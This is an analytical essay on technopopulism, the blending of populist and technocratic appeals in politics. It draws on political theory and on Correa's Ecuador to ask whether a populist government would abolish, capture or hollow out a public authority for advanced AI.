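# Technopopulism: populist leaders' use of experts and AI, and what it means for an AGI authority

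## Populism, technocracy and a public authority for advanced AI

Technopopulism is politics that combines appeals to the people with appeals to competence. A technopopulist leader claims to speak for the whole nation and to have the technically correct answers to its problems. Someone who believes both claims has little use for parties, parliaments, courts or independent agencies, which exist largely to air disagreement and check decisions. Political scientists developed the idea from European and Latin American cases. It now also applies to governments, chiefly those of El Salvador and the United States, that have begun to bring AI and technology executives into the state. Some American legislators now want a public authority over the most advanced AI systems, and a populist government that inherited one could either close it or use it.

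### Populism, technocracy and mediation

Few politicians call themselves populists, and most people who use the word mean it as a criticism. But the political scientists Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, in *Populism*, give it a definition that many scholars share. They treat populism as an ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. They call the ideology "thin-centered" because it offers little on subjects such as taxes or schools, so populists must borrow the rest of their programme from elsewhere. Alberto Fujimori in Peru borrowed from free-market economics in the 1990s, and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela borrowed from the radical left a decade later. The definition also allows populists to borrow a faith in engineers.

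On this account, the line between the people and the elite is moral, so a populist who wins office doesn't automatically become part of the elite. He can keep blaming hidden forces for whatever goes wrong.

Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, thinks hostility to elites is a poor marker of populism, since keeping an eye on the powerful is standard advice in civics textbooks. In BBVA OpenMind's *The Rise and Rise of Populism*, he identifies populists by their claim that they alone legitimately represent the "real people". One of his examples is a referendum that Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held in 2016 on whether the European Union could settle refugees in the country without parliament's consent. Of those who voted, 98 per cent gave the answer Orbán wanted, but turnout was too low for the result to be valid. Orbán counted those who hadn't voted as a silent majority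 on his side.

Under Müller's definition, the American senator Bernie Sanders is not a populist. Müller told Jonny Thakkar in an interview in early 2025 that Sanders attacks oligarchs but has never suggested that people who work on Wall Street aren't real Americans. This matters for AI politics because Sanders is a sponsor of one of the most ambitious bills for an AI authority. A looser definition would confuse matters by counting him as a populist trying to build an expert body.

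The two accounts share enough to define populism, for working purposes, as the claim that a corrupt elite stands against a unified people and that politics should carry out the people's will directly. In a town divided over whether to build a bypass, for example, a populist candidate for mayor might tell voters that the town wants the road, that landowners have bought the council, and that the residents who object at public meetings don't speak for the town.

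Technocracy is rule justified by expertise, so a decision is considered right because experts made it. In the same town, the technocratic solution is to have a traffic engineer run a model and build whatever route it produces. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani 2017) compares technocracy and populism as forms of representation. Voters entrust authority to experts under technocracy and delegate it to a leader under populism. The experts work out the general interest by reasoning, while the leader equates it with what the people supposedly want.

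Both leave out mediation, the process by which parties, parliaments, courts, interest groups and the press turn conflicting interests into decisions. In the town, farmers and shopkeepers lobby for different routes, two parties each adopt one, the local paper prints the costs, and the council votes after a hearing. The losers can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti stress in *Populism and Technocracy* that parties reshape demands as well as pass them upward, combining the farmers' complaint with a dozen others into a rival account of the common good.

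A system that works this way is a party democracy. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti add to the definition that its decisions are legitimate because of the procedure that produced them, whether or not they match some truth that existed beforehand. Opposition is therefore legitimate too, since nobody could have known the right answer before the argument. Populists and technocrats both claim to know the answer already, whether it is what the people want or what works, and some theorists conclude that the two are closer than they look.

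### Why governments insulate some bodies

Party democracies still put some decisions out of politicians' daily reach through insulation. This means legally protecting a body from elected leaders, for example with fixed terms, removal only for cause, or its own budget. The standard example is the central bank. Politicians facing an election tend to want low interest rates, which lift the economy before the vote but raise inflation later. *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (Brookings, 2025) explains that a central banker whom the government can't easily dismiss can raise rates even when that is unpopular. Research finds that economies with independent central banks tend to have lower and steadier inflation.

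The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has all three kinds of protection. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself, mainly from interest on securities it owns, so Congress doesn't decide what it spends. But Congress set its goals, which the Federal Reserve (2019) lists as maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the bank's leaders regularly testify to Congress about their progress. Ben Bernanke, then the chair, defended this arrangement, rather than "unconditional independence", in a 2010 speech that Brookings quotes. He said that government should set the goals and that the bank must show the public it is pursuing them, which requires openness about its outlook and strategy.

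Insulating an agency from presidential control became much harder in the United States on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer regulator, without showing cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that most independent agencies had relied on. The dissenting justices listed other bodies whose heads the president could now dismiss at will, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). That commission licenses reactors and is probably the closest thing in American government to a licensing agency for dangerous AI.

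On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook remain a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continues. Donald Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. The Federal Reserve is thus an exception, though apparently a narrow one. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* points to a footnote in which Chief Justice John Roberts declined to extend the protection to any new powers "attenuated from monetary policy". So Congress could not count on protecting an AI regulator by placing it inside the central bank. Unless the Court finds another exception, the president could fire the leaders of a new American AI authority with executive powers because they disagreed with him.

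### What an AGI authority might do

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. An AGI authority would be a public body that licenses, tests, oversees or runs the most advanced AI systems. No such authority exists, although bills and papers have proposed one and the US government has a centre that tests AI models. Any claim about how a populist would treat an AGI authority is therefore an inference from how populists have treated other institutions.

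The proposals differ a good deal in how much power they would put in one place. The bill summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026) is at the strong end. It would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need the agency's approval before deploying an advanced system, and violators could face up to twenty years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had so far done little to rein in the industry. The agency would have a great deal of power and very little insulation from politics, since it would sit at cabinet level, where the head normally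 answers directly to the president, and the independent scientists would serve on an advisory board.

Other legislators would start by testing AI systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, notes the wide range of options for that system, including licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation.

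A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would divide the work among more bodies. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, licensed private firms would check the most powerful models and report to the federal testing centre at least twice a year. If a firm found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. A president who wanted to stop a rival's model under this scheme would have to convince a judge.

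An authority could also work through hardware. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so an authority that controlled the chips could decide who trains one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement on secure chips, alongside national regulation, an international AI agency and a joint project between allied governments and companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the US government gathers AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The government could in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models by monopolising the necessary computing power, without nationalising any company. The idea has official support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged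 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

### Abolition, capture and hollowing out

An office of AI scientists with a veto over popular products looks like an easy target for populist politics, and most people would expect a populist to shut it down. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser describe how populists accuse bureaucracies, parties and big organisations of distorting the true link between leader and people. During the 2016 Brexit campaign, the British minister Michael Gove said on television that the country had had enough of experts.

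Müller, by contrast, argues that populists in power "occupy" the state if they have a large enough majority and weak enough opponents. Soon after taking office in 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, set about changing the civil service law so that it could put loyalists into posts meant to be non-partisan. Poland's Law and Justice party moved quickly against the independence of the courts. Many governments reward their friends, but Müller thinks populists can do so openly and with a moral argument, because they believe the people are merely taking possession of what belongs to them.

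Müller's evidence is limited here because it comes mostly from courts, media regulators and the general civil service, which differ in many ways from a technical licensing body. In the interview with Thakkar, he also warned against applying the lesson directly to the United States, since Hungary is small and centralised and Orbán needed to capture only two or three institutions. Still, dislike of experts doesn't settle whether a leader would try to capture an agency, because a leader can despise its staff and very much want its powers.

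The first of three distinct outcomes is abolition, in which the government closes the authority and its powers either end or pass to another body. If licensing lapses, companies can release what they like. If the president's office takes over licensing, closing the authority concentrates a power that it appeared to remove.

A captured authority keeps its powers but comes to serve the ruler or an interest group instead of its legal purpose. A captured AGI authority might approve a friendly company's model within a week and keep finding safety problems in a critic's model. It might also serve the industry as a whole, with no populist involved.

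A hollowed-out authority still exists in law but lacks the staff, money, leadership or publications to do its work. Applications pile up, or officials approve them without reading them. This can look like capture from outside, but an observer can tell them apart by checking whether anyone still uses the authority's powers. A government can also move from hollowing out to capture, for example by underfunding and understaffing an agency for two years and then filling it with its own people.

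### A test for capture

Elected governments have every right to direct public bodies. A new president who appoints an ally to run the AGI authority, loosens its thresholds and tells it to hurry up is doing what voters chose a president to do, however unwise the policy. Nor can dismissal at will be the sign of capture, since after *Slaughter* it is the ordinary legal position of most American agency heads. Three questions do a better job of separating capture from direction:

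1. Does the legal purpose still govern decisions? The best evidence comes from similar cases. If two models perform alike in testing and the one whose maker supports the president gets a licence, some other purpose is probably at work. The Supreme Court took a comparable approach in *Cook*, where it asked whether the stated cause for removal showed real unfitness or only a wish for a "more congenial" replacement.

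2. Can findings displease the ruler? One looks for a recent finding that cost the leader something, and then for what happened to the officials who made it. A quiet period with no dismissals proves little. Roberts observed that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would weigh that in deciding "what to say and how to vote".

3. Does the authority publish its reasons and results? If it doesn't, outsiders have little chance of answering either of the other questions.

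The test is easier to apply to a central bank than it would be to an AGI authority. Anyone can compare the inflation rate with the bank's target, but AI safety has no such number. The *Washington Examiner* piece concedes that researchers can learn a lot by probing a model and still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A captured authority could therefore clear a bad model or block a good one and defend either decision in respectable technical language. Some secrecy would also be legitimate, because detailed results might show readers how to misuse the system. An honest authority could still publish its standard, its verdict and a summary of its reasons.

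The question about legal purpose can also mislead, because a ruler with a loyal legislature can rewrite the statute, as Fidesz did with the civil service law. The authority may then serve the ruler while obeying its legal purpose. In that case, legal compliance is very weak evidence that the authority is independent of the ruler, and the evidence has to come from whether it ever publishes anything unwelcome to the government.

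## How theorists came to see populism and technocracy as allies

Until about 2015, European political scientists usually saw populism and technocracy as opposing forces that strengthened each other. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti collect several versions of this view. Mark Leonard, writing about the euro crisis in 2011, called them "two contradictory and mutually reinforcing forces" and thought that the European Union's success as a bureaucratic project had fuelled a populist backlash in its member states. Vivien Schmidt, in a 2006 book on democracy in Europe, paired "policy without politics", in which European officials settled questions that voters never got to argue about, with "politics without policy", in which national parties fought elections over matters they no longer controlled. In 2013 Claus Offe wrote of a "deep divorce" between a populist mass politics that had no visible effect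 on citizens' core interests and an elite policymaking that had no roots in politics.

It is easy to see populism and technocracy as opposites, since populists and technocrats criticize each other so harshly. This view also seems to offer a remedy, because a country with too much of one could adopt a little of the other. If the view is right, a populist government would naturally oppose an expert agency for advanced AI, and the main uncertainty would be how long the agency lasted.

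### The shared target

Chris Bickerton, who teaches politics at Cambridge, and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti, a political theorist at the City College of New York, began their article with an odd similarity between two opposing camps, populists and technocrats. Marine Le Pen, then leader of the French far right, said that her party was neither left nor right. Mario Monti, the economist who led an Italian government during the euro crisis, presented himself as non-partisan and pragmatic, which is nearly the same claim. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti concluded that populists and technocrats both oppose party democracy and object to its two defining features, mediation by parties and legitimacy through procedure. A party in such a system wants to win but knows that it speaks for only a part of society and may have to bargain with its opponents next year.

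To show that the case for populism and the case for technocracy both attack this system, the article examines one defender of each.

Unusually, Ernesto Laclau's *On Populist Reason* (2005) treats populism as a normal and valuable part of politics. Laclau describes how a "people" comes into being. Suppose some residents of a city want clean water, others cheaper rents and others safer streets. They have little in common until the authorities ignore all of them. The ignored demands then form a chain, the residents name a common culprit, and one demand comes to represent all the rest. Whoever supports it is now "the people", and the culprit is the elite. Laclau contrasts this with a "logic of difference", in which the state handles each demand separately, for example by sending the water complaint to the water department. He thinks a society run entirely this way, whether by a welfare state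 or by the market, would have no politics left.

Laclau thus offers a choice between populism and administration. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti object that he treats party democracy as a form of administration without realising it. He dismisses mediation because he associates the word with Hegel's philosophy, in which reason eventually reconciles every conflict. But mediation doesn't depend on that philosophy. When a party recruits both the tenants and the water campaigners, each group has to adjust its demands to fit a programme the other can support. In Laclau's chain the demands stay the same, and only the shared enemy holds them together. Laclau himself accepts the awkward result that a populist movement would fall apart without the elite it promises to abolish.

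Laclau's theory also gives little place to procedure. Once one demand stands for the whole people, anyone who opposes it is opposing the people, and compromising with them makes little sense. Laclau hardly mentions majority rule or individual rights and gives far more space to the emotional bond that lets a part stand for the whole. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti see a similarity to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who thought that acclamation by a crowd could express the people's unity better than a ballot, which divides them. They grant that Laclau never rejects majority rule, and make the weaker but fair objection that nothing in his theory would stop a populist from rejecting it.

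The defender of technocracy is the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon. He begins *Democratic Legitimacy* (2011) with the problem that the winning side in an election is only part of the people but governs in everyone's name. He traces this to the Abbé Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, who treated a majority as equivalent to unanimity and never made clear whether he meant this as a legal fiction or the truth. Since no single method can represent the whole people, Rosanvallon wants several. An independent civil service can identify with the general interest, and central banks, expert commissions and similar authorities can be impartial between particular interests. In his scheme, these bodies share sovereign power with parliament rather than serving under it.

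Rosanvallon portrays parties as vehicles for private interests, hard to tell from lobbies, and treats a majority vote as a claim that one part equals the whole. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti answer that voters mostly choose between programmes, which are the product of much bargaining within and between parties. They also object to his treatment of elections as a practical substitute for unanimity, because it implies that the general will exists before anyone votes and that a vote roughly measures it. Some people may then be better at measuring it than others, and it becomes hard to explain why they shouldn't be in charge. In this book, Rosanvallon mainly attacks the idea that winning an election is enough. He mentions populism only twice, though he had attacked it at length in earlier work.

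Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti argue that populists and technocrats both assume a right answer exists before the political argument starts, whereas party democracy rests on denying this. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat party democracy as a midpoint between populism and technocracy. If a town balanced a beloved mayor against a powerful chief engineer, both would claim to know what was good for everyone, and the farmers and shopkeepers would still have no legitimate way to disagree about the bypass. *Technopopulism* (2021), the book that followed, accordingly rejects the hope that populism and technocracy will offset each other in the right "dose". By the same reasoning, putting a popular president in charge of an expert AI agency would not give anyone a new way to contest its decisions.

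The article's argument rests on two books by two theorists. The article acknowledges this and calls them exemplary rather than representative. It shows that a defence of populism and a defence of technocracy can share premises, but politicians may not hold those premises, or may not act on them if they do.

### Will and reason

Two years later, Caramani, a political scientist then at the University of Zurich, broadened the comparison by asking what each side thinks a representative is for. He treats populism, technocracy and government by parties as ideal types, simplified models that no real country matches exactly.

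He finds four things that populists and technocrats share. Both believe that a society has a single common interest. Both therefore see politics as finding and carrying out what is good for all, and see no need to divide things up between competing groups. Both want nothing to stand between the people and those who govern. And both see no need for accountability. In their view, voters shouldn't punish a leader who is one with them or an expert whose work they can't judge, and courts and treaties shouldn't hold up something that is good for everyone.

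They nevertheless make opposite complaints about parties. Populists say that parties have become part of the state and stopped listening to voters, while technocrats say that parties listen far too much, because they follow the polls and put off anything unpopular until after the election. The table gives a simplified version of the rest of Caramani's comparison.

| | Populism | Technocracy | Party government |
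|---|---|---|---|
| How to find the common good | Through the people's will | Through expert reasoning | Through competition and compromise |
| Why voters trust their rulers | "They are like us" | "They are not like us" | They offered a programme and must answer for it |
| What voters do | Keep renewing their consent | Very little | Choose between programmes |
| How rulers see opponents | As corrupt | As irrational | As legitimate rivals |

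Caramani points out that a populist leader usually decides what the people's will is, and questioning him amounts to questioning them. In theory he is a delegate who does what the people tell him, the opposite of an expert acting on his own judgement, but in practice he has as much discretion as the technocrat. This is probably where the alliance is easiest to see in government. The leader can take his aims from the people's will, as he defines it, and hire experts to supply the means, and no one is in a position to tell him that he has either wrong.

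Jan-Werner Müller reached a similar conclusion from his own definition of populism. In Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Populism and Technocracy in Twenty-First-Century Europe*, he argues that populism and technocracy are both anti-pluralist, since populists recognise only one authentic voice of the people and technocrats only one correct policy. Urbinati argues in *Democracy disfigured* that democracy depends on keeping the forum where citizens form opinions separate from the institutions that make decisions, and she describes three ways of damaging democracy. "Unpolitical" democracy discredits opinion in favour of expertise, populist democracy polarises the forum, and plebiscitary democracy turns the forum into something closer to a show. Her account leaves more room for populists and technocrats to do different kinds of harm, and it doesn't depend on favouring political parties.

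### From a shared critique to a way of winning elections

The 2021 book made a bolder claim, about what politicians have to do to win elections rather than what two philosophies have in common. Its chapter *The Concept of Technopopulism* says earlier uses of the word were confused and defines technopopulism as "an organizing logic of electoral competition" that combines populist and technocratic language and ways of organising.

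Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti attribute the change to the decline of the mass party. For much of the twentieth century, an ideology was a way of life as well as a set of opinions. Dutch society, for example, was divided into religious and secular "pillars", and a person's pillar could determine which newspaper he read and which football club he supported. Bickerton told Laczó, in *The New Logic of Democratic Politics*, that this world began to break up in the 1960s and that the new logic took hold in the 1990s and 2000s. Parties that no longer grew out of a particular group had to appeal to everybody, and there are few ways to do that. A politician can say that he speaks for the people as a whole or that he is good at the job, and he loses little by saying both.

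In *Interview with Carlo Invernizzi Accetti* (Invernizzi Accetti and Gordon-Farleigh, 2023), Invernizzi Accetti argues that competence decides an election only when the candidates want roughly the same thing. A socialist and a liberal in 1950 disagreed about what kind of society to build, so asking which of them was the better manager would have been beside the point. Experts mattered then, but inside parties whose members already agreed on the goal. After Margaret Thatcher persuaded much of Britain that there was no alternative to the market economy, much of the remaining debate was about managing it well.

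The book describes three varieties of technopopulism, each with a different kind of expert. In New Labour, as Tony Blair called his party in the 1990s, technopopulism worked through the party itself. Blair said that "what matters is what works", described Labour as the political wing of the British people, and applied the phrase "the people's" to subjects as different as Princess Diana and the Millennium Dome. He also weakened the trade unions inside the party, and the pollster took over much of their role in telling the leadership what people wanted. Invernizzi Accetti considers the pollster a technopopulist figure in his own right, because he uses science to find out what the people think. But poll respondents answer as separate individuals, so unlike a union they can't bargain with the leader or withdraw their support as a body.

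Italy's Five Star Movement looked for expertise among its supporters. The comedian Beppe Grillo founded it with Gianroberto Casaleggio, an internet entrepreneur who believed that the web could pool the practical knowledge of nurses, engineers and teachers to solve public problems. Grillo once said that a housewife would make a better finance minister than a politician because she at least knew how to balance a budget. In this view, every citizen is an expert who takes part in politics because of what they know rather than to defend their interests.

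Emmanuel Macron's version of technopopulism centers on the leader. He attacked the French political class from outside the established parties, through En Marche, a movement that shared his initials, and he presented himself as the people's problem-solver. In a televised debate during the 2017 election, he exposed Le Pen's confusion about how France would leave the euro. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Chris Bickerton Defines Technopopulism*, Bickerton said that she lost partly because she was not technopopulist enough, and that she had been working on appearing competent ever since.

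The theory also explains why politics became so bitter while the parties' policies grew more alike. Nobody in mainstream European politics now proposes to abolish private property, as serious parties once did. Bickerton argues in the conversation with Laczó that people find it fairly easy to live with a rival who has different values, but they see a rival who rejects the truth as wrong and perhaps dishonest. This is plausible, but the bitterness could have other causes, and the interview provides no way to separate them.

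### Experts brought into politics

A technopopulist politician keeps power and uses expertise as a reason for holding it. Readers new to the term may confuse this with central bankers and regulators taking over decisions from elected politicians, as when a parliament gives a central bank control of interest rates. Bickerton's essay in the New Statesman (2020) explicitly distinguishes the two. It accepts that governments still hand decisions to independent bodies, but treats this as a separate development.

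Bickerton's best examples come from the pandemic. Boris Johnson, who had won an election by setting the people against parliament, spent the spring of 2020 flanked by scientific advisers. Bickerton told Democracy Paradox that most governments brought scientists into politics, to stand next to the prime minister and comment on the figures, rather than giving the decisions to independent scientific bodies. Donald Trump produced experts of his own and offered his own reading of the data, so the American argument became one of "my expert versus yours". Macron's entourage let it be known that he had learned enough about the virus to decide without the scientists.

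These cases suggest that a technopopulist welcomes experts who answer to him. He needs them because competence is half of what he offers voters. But he has no use for an expert with the legal power to overrule him in public, since that expert would be claiming access to the truth that he is supposed to have himself. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti do not put it in quite these terms, and the step from how politicians use advisers to how they would treat a regulator is an inference. Still, it gives a reason to doubt the older prediction that a populist would close an expert AI agency. He might prefer to keep the experts and remove their power to overrule him.

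Blair is an awkward case for this inference. Within days of taking office in 1997, his government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates, a very clear transfer of power to experts. Perhaps a new Labour government needed to convince financial markets that it would not cause inflation, and could do so only by giving up the power to cause it. If so, even a technopopulist will tolerate an independent body when its independence is more useful to him than its obedience. An AI company or a foreign government might one day give a leader a similar reason to accept an independent AI authority, but it is hard to say how often a leader would find that reason sufficient.

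Bickerton argues in the New Statesman that expertise has authority because it comes from outside politics, and loses that authority once politicians use it against one another. The public also soon notices that evidence alone can't determine policy. Epidemiologists could estimate how many lives a lockdown would save, but their expertise couldn't settle how much the young should give up to protect the old. A leader who wants an agency's approval to be credible therefore has a motive to keep the agency looking independent, which would make capture harder to detect.

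### A label that fits too many people

A concept that covers Blair, Macron and Grillo may be too broad. In *The Age of Technopopulism*, a review of the book for Damage, George Hoare admired much of the analysis but was uneasy about the word. If market-friendly centrists such as Blair and Macron are populists of a kind, he asked, what should one call Jeremy Corbyn or Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing leaders who campaigned against everything such centrists stood for? He then offered a reply in the book's defence, that even Corbyn's Labour Party set six "tests" for any Brexit deal, as if the matter were technical. That is rather thin evidence, since a party can write almost any demand as a list of tests.

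Bickerton and his co-author reply that technopopulism is a feature of the political field, not of particular politicians, much like the rules of a game whose players have different styles. Bickerton illustrated this for Democracy Paradox with the Czech Republic, where the billionaire prime minister Andrej Babiš promised to run the state like a firm. His most prominent challenger in 2021 was the Pirate Party, which combined a broad popular appeal with its own faith in technology. Bickerton found it "entirely unsurprising" that one kind of technopopulism would give rise to another. Olzi (2024), in *La democrazia in pericolo*, makes the same point by describing two poles, neither of which belongs to any party, and some politicians may be near both.

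This reply answers the charge of mislabelling people, but it raises the question of what would count against the theory if government and opposition are both technopopulist. The best answer is a large party that openly stood for workers or for Catholics and won by turning out its own people. Parties like that dominated Western Europe within living memory. The theory is therefore informative when comparing 1955 with 2015, but much less so when comparing two candidates in the same election, which is the comparison needed to predict what a given president will do to a given agency.

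The definition of populism used here, which sets a unified people against a corrupt elite, sorts the three examples better. Grillo clearly qualifies. Macron is a borderline case because he ran against the political class, and according to a 2022 review in City Journal, the book quotes Rosanvallon calling him an "elegant version of populism". Blair claimed to speak for the whole nation, but his story has no obvious corrupt elite, except perhaps the old guard of his own party. *Beyond binaries*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, separates "corporate" from "insurgent" populists but still sees the two converging. It seems better to use "technopopulism" for the general style of politics and "technocratic populism" for leaders who meet both parts of the definition.

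More recent writing has mostly stretched the label further. In *The Techno Populist Convergence* (Compact, 2025), Alex Hochuli, who has written a book with Hoare, applies it to Donald Tusk in Poland, Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. He makes a decent case that they are heading in a similar direction. But we learn very little about either Tusk or Erdoğan from a label that fits both, since Tusk spent years opposing populists and Erdoğan has held power for more than two decades in a system with far weaker checks.

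### Whether Rosanvallon is a technocrat

Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti admit that Rosanvallon is a surprising choice to represent technocracy. He keeps elections and presents his argument as a way of enriching popular sovereignty. Their direct evidence that he has technocracy in mind is also weaker than it looks. In one passage they quote, he is explaining where the word came from. In another, he is reporting that early critics saw independent agencies as symbols of "technocratic and bureaucratic arrogance", which doesn't mean he accepts the criticism.

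Their better argument concerns the structure of Rosanvallon's theory, which puts expert bodies beside the elected assembly rather than under it and assumes that there is a general will for them to approximate. Caramani's account is useful for judging this argument. He holds that technocrats gain power by abandoning impartiality, when they stop choosing the means and start setting the goals. By that standard, a central bank that pursues a target set by the legislature is not fully technocratic, however independent it is, and Rosanvallon would not be a technocrat if he defended only bodies of that kind. But he says that such bodies share in sovereignty, which sounds like more than choosing means. Calling him a technocrat is therefore somewhat unfair to his intentions, though it describes fairly accurately where his argument could lead.

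The dispute matters because a public authority for advanced AI is the kind of impartial body that Rosanvallon defends. Whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon is a factual question, and a person can think it has a right answer without thinking that every political question does. But how much risk the public should accept in exchange for cheaper medicine is a choice about goals. If the law leaves that choice to the authority's scientists, the complaint that nobody elected them will have some force, even when it comes from a populist who may be trying to seize the authority.

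### Expertise as a style or as something more

One objection is that populists may talk about competence only while campaigning. Justin Kempf, the host of Democracy Paradox, raised versions of this objection with Bickerton. Kempf pointed out that Five Star had flirted with opposition to vaccines, an odd position for a movement with a technocratic side. He also asked whether a technopopulist who wins office has to choose between governing as a populist and as a technocrat.

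On vaccines, Bickerton replied that Grillo distrusts the establishment's knowledge, not knowledge itself. Grillo's stage shows had long included detailed exposures of corporate and political scandals, and he never claimed that facts don't matter. This is a fair description of Grillo but a risky defence of the theory. Technocracy is supposed to mean rule by people who know, so there has to be some way to tell whether they do. If a confident amateur who has collected some evidence counts as an expert, then almost any politician who claims to be right is partly a technocrat.

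Bickerton denied that governing requires a choice between populism and technocracy. He thinks critics like to believe populists have no policies because it lets them look down on populist voters. He also noted that experts were moving into politics, with the former central bankers Mario Draghi and Janet Yellen taking political office and needing to find a popular manner. But these examples mostly show who speaks for a government. They don't show that expert advice changed what the government did, or that a minister ever gave way to it.

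Hochuli, in Compact, claims that the synthesis is "no longer merely rhetorical and stylistic". He cites Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, who has become a strong advocate of American protection for Europe, and Tusk's party, which has adopted the populists' language on migration. These examples are good evidence that populists and their opponents have been borrowing each other's positions. They provide little evidence about the role of expertise, because a populist can change position on the Atlantic alliance without consulting experts.

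The theory is also built largely on election campaigns in France, Italy and Britain. It can explain why a leader would want experts around him, but other evidence is needed to show how he treats them after ten years in power. Bickerton told Laczó that technopopulism works within electoral competition rather than replacing it. He could imagine it leading beyond democracy, but said he and his co-author had not observed that. Olzi, writing three years after the book, is more worried about technopopulism's effect on representation and notes the doubt over whether countries such as Hungary and Turkey belong in the same analysis as liberal democracies. Those are among the countries where populists have had the most time to reshape the state.

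In *Technopopulisme* (2025), the anthropologist Bernard Müller starts from an older meaning of the word, which the scholar Marco Deseriis defined in 2017 as the belief that digital technology can make government by the people possible. Five Star fits that meaning as well. But Bernard Müller thinks the technology has mostly given rulers and companies power over citizens. His main example is Aadhaar, the Indian system that identifies more than a billion people by their fingerprints and irises and controls their access to many public services. He sees artificial intelligence as the next step. It is promised as progress, but it is introduced without much democratic debate and, in his view, shifts power to private firms.

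His account is sweeping, and it treats Modi's India and the Chinese app WeChat as if they differed only in degree. But it identifies a dependence on AI suppliers that Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti leave aside. For them, expertise is mainly a claim that a politician makes about himself or the people around him, and a leader can replace an adviser who becomes inconvenient. Advanced AI comes from a handful of companies that own the models and the chips and employ most of the people who understand them. A leader who builds his reputation for competence on their systems may find it much harder to replace the supplier than to replace his chief scientist.

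## Populists who ruled in the name of expertise, and the voters who back them

Rafael Correa governed Ecuador from 2007 to 2017, long enough to show how a technocratic populist uses experts in office. He was an economics professor with a doctorate from the University of Illinois, and he had never belonged to a party when he first ran for president in 2006. Ecuador had had seven heads of government in ten years, and a banking collapse had sent thousands of people abroad. Correa said he would end the rule of the parties by closing Congress and having an elected assembly write a new constitution, and he did both within two years.

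### Ecuador's planners

Correa's experts worked mainly in the national planning secretariat, SENPLADES, according to the sociologist Carlos de la Torre's *Populismo Tecnocrático no Equador* (2013). The secretariat wrote the development plan, oversaw public investment, redesigned the structure of government and trained civil servants. Earlier populists in the region, such as Fujimori, had left the economy to free-market economists, whereas Correa's planners came from universities and non-governmental organisations and filled their papers with postcolonial theory and political ecology. Their stated goal was *sumak kawsay*, a Quechua phrase for a good life in harmony with the community and with nature, and they also expected Ecuador to be exporting nanotechnology by 2030.

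The planners believed they served society as a whole, while unions, student groups and indigenous organisations served only themselves. Correa's government acted on this belief. Since 1988 indigenous organisations had run their own bilingual schools, choosing teachers and curriculum while the central government controlled the budget. Correa's government treated this as a kind of privatisation and gave the schools to the education ministry. It tried to break the main teachers' union. It also bypassed the leaders of CONAIE, the largest indigenous federation, by dealing with local members directly and reviving rival groups. By 2013 more than two hundred indigenous and peasant leaders faced terrorism charges over their campaigns against open-pit mining. A court also sentenced an editor and three board members of the private newspaper *El Universo* to three years in prison and fined the paper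 40 million dollars over a hostile editorial. Correa then pardoned them.

Correa addressed the public himself, spending about three hours every Saturday on national radio and television, where he explained policy with PowerPoint slides, attacked journalists and sometimes asked the audience a yes-or-no question. In *El Tecnopopulismo de Rafael Correa*, de la Torre observes that Correa was both the expert and the charismatic leader, whereas earlier populists had hired experts. A planner who disagreed with him was therefore disagreeing with both the most powerful economist in the country and the man who spoke for the people.

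Alberto Acosta, another economist, had been Correa's energy minister and then president of the assembly that wrote the 2008 constitution. He wanted more time for debate, but Correa wanted the text finished, and Acosta resigned. De la Torre reports that Correa accused assembly members from his own movement of infantile leftism and stopped them from supporting legal abortion.

The planners' own ideas fared little better when they threatened revenue. Environmentalists and CONAIE argued that *sumak kawsay* ruled out large new mines. Correa replied that Ecuador couldn't go begging while it sat on a sack of gold, and kept his mining policy. The planners stayed in their jobs, but de la Torre found that in practice they relied on the old methods of extracting resources and protecting domestic industry. Posner (2022), in *Buen Vivir under Correa*, similarly contrasts the government's language of participation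 with what he calls "rentier populism", politics that depends on income from natural resources.

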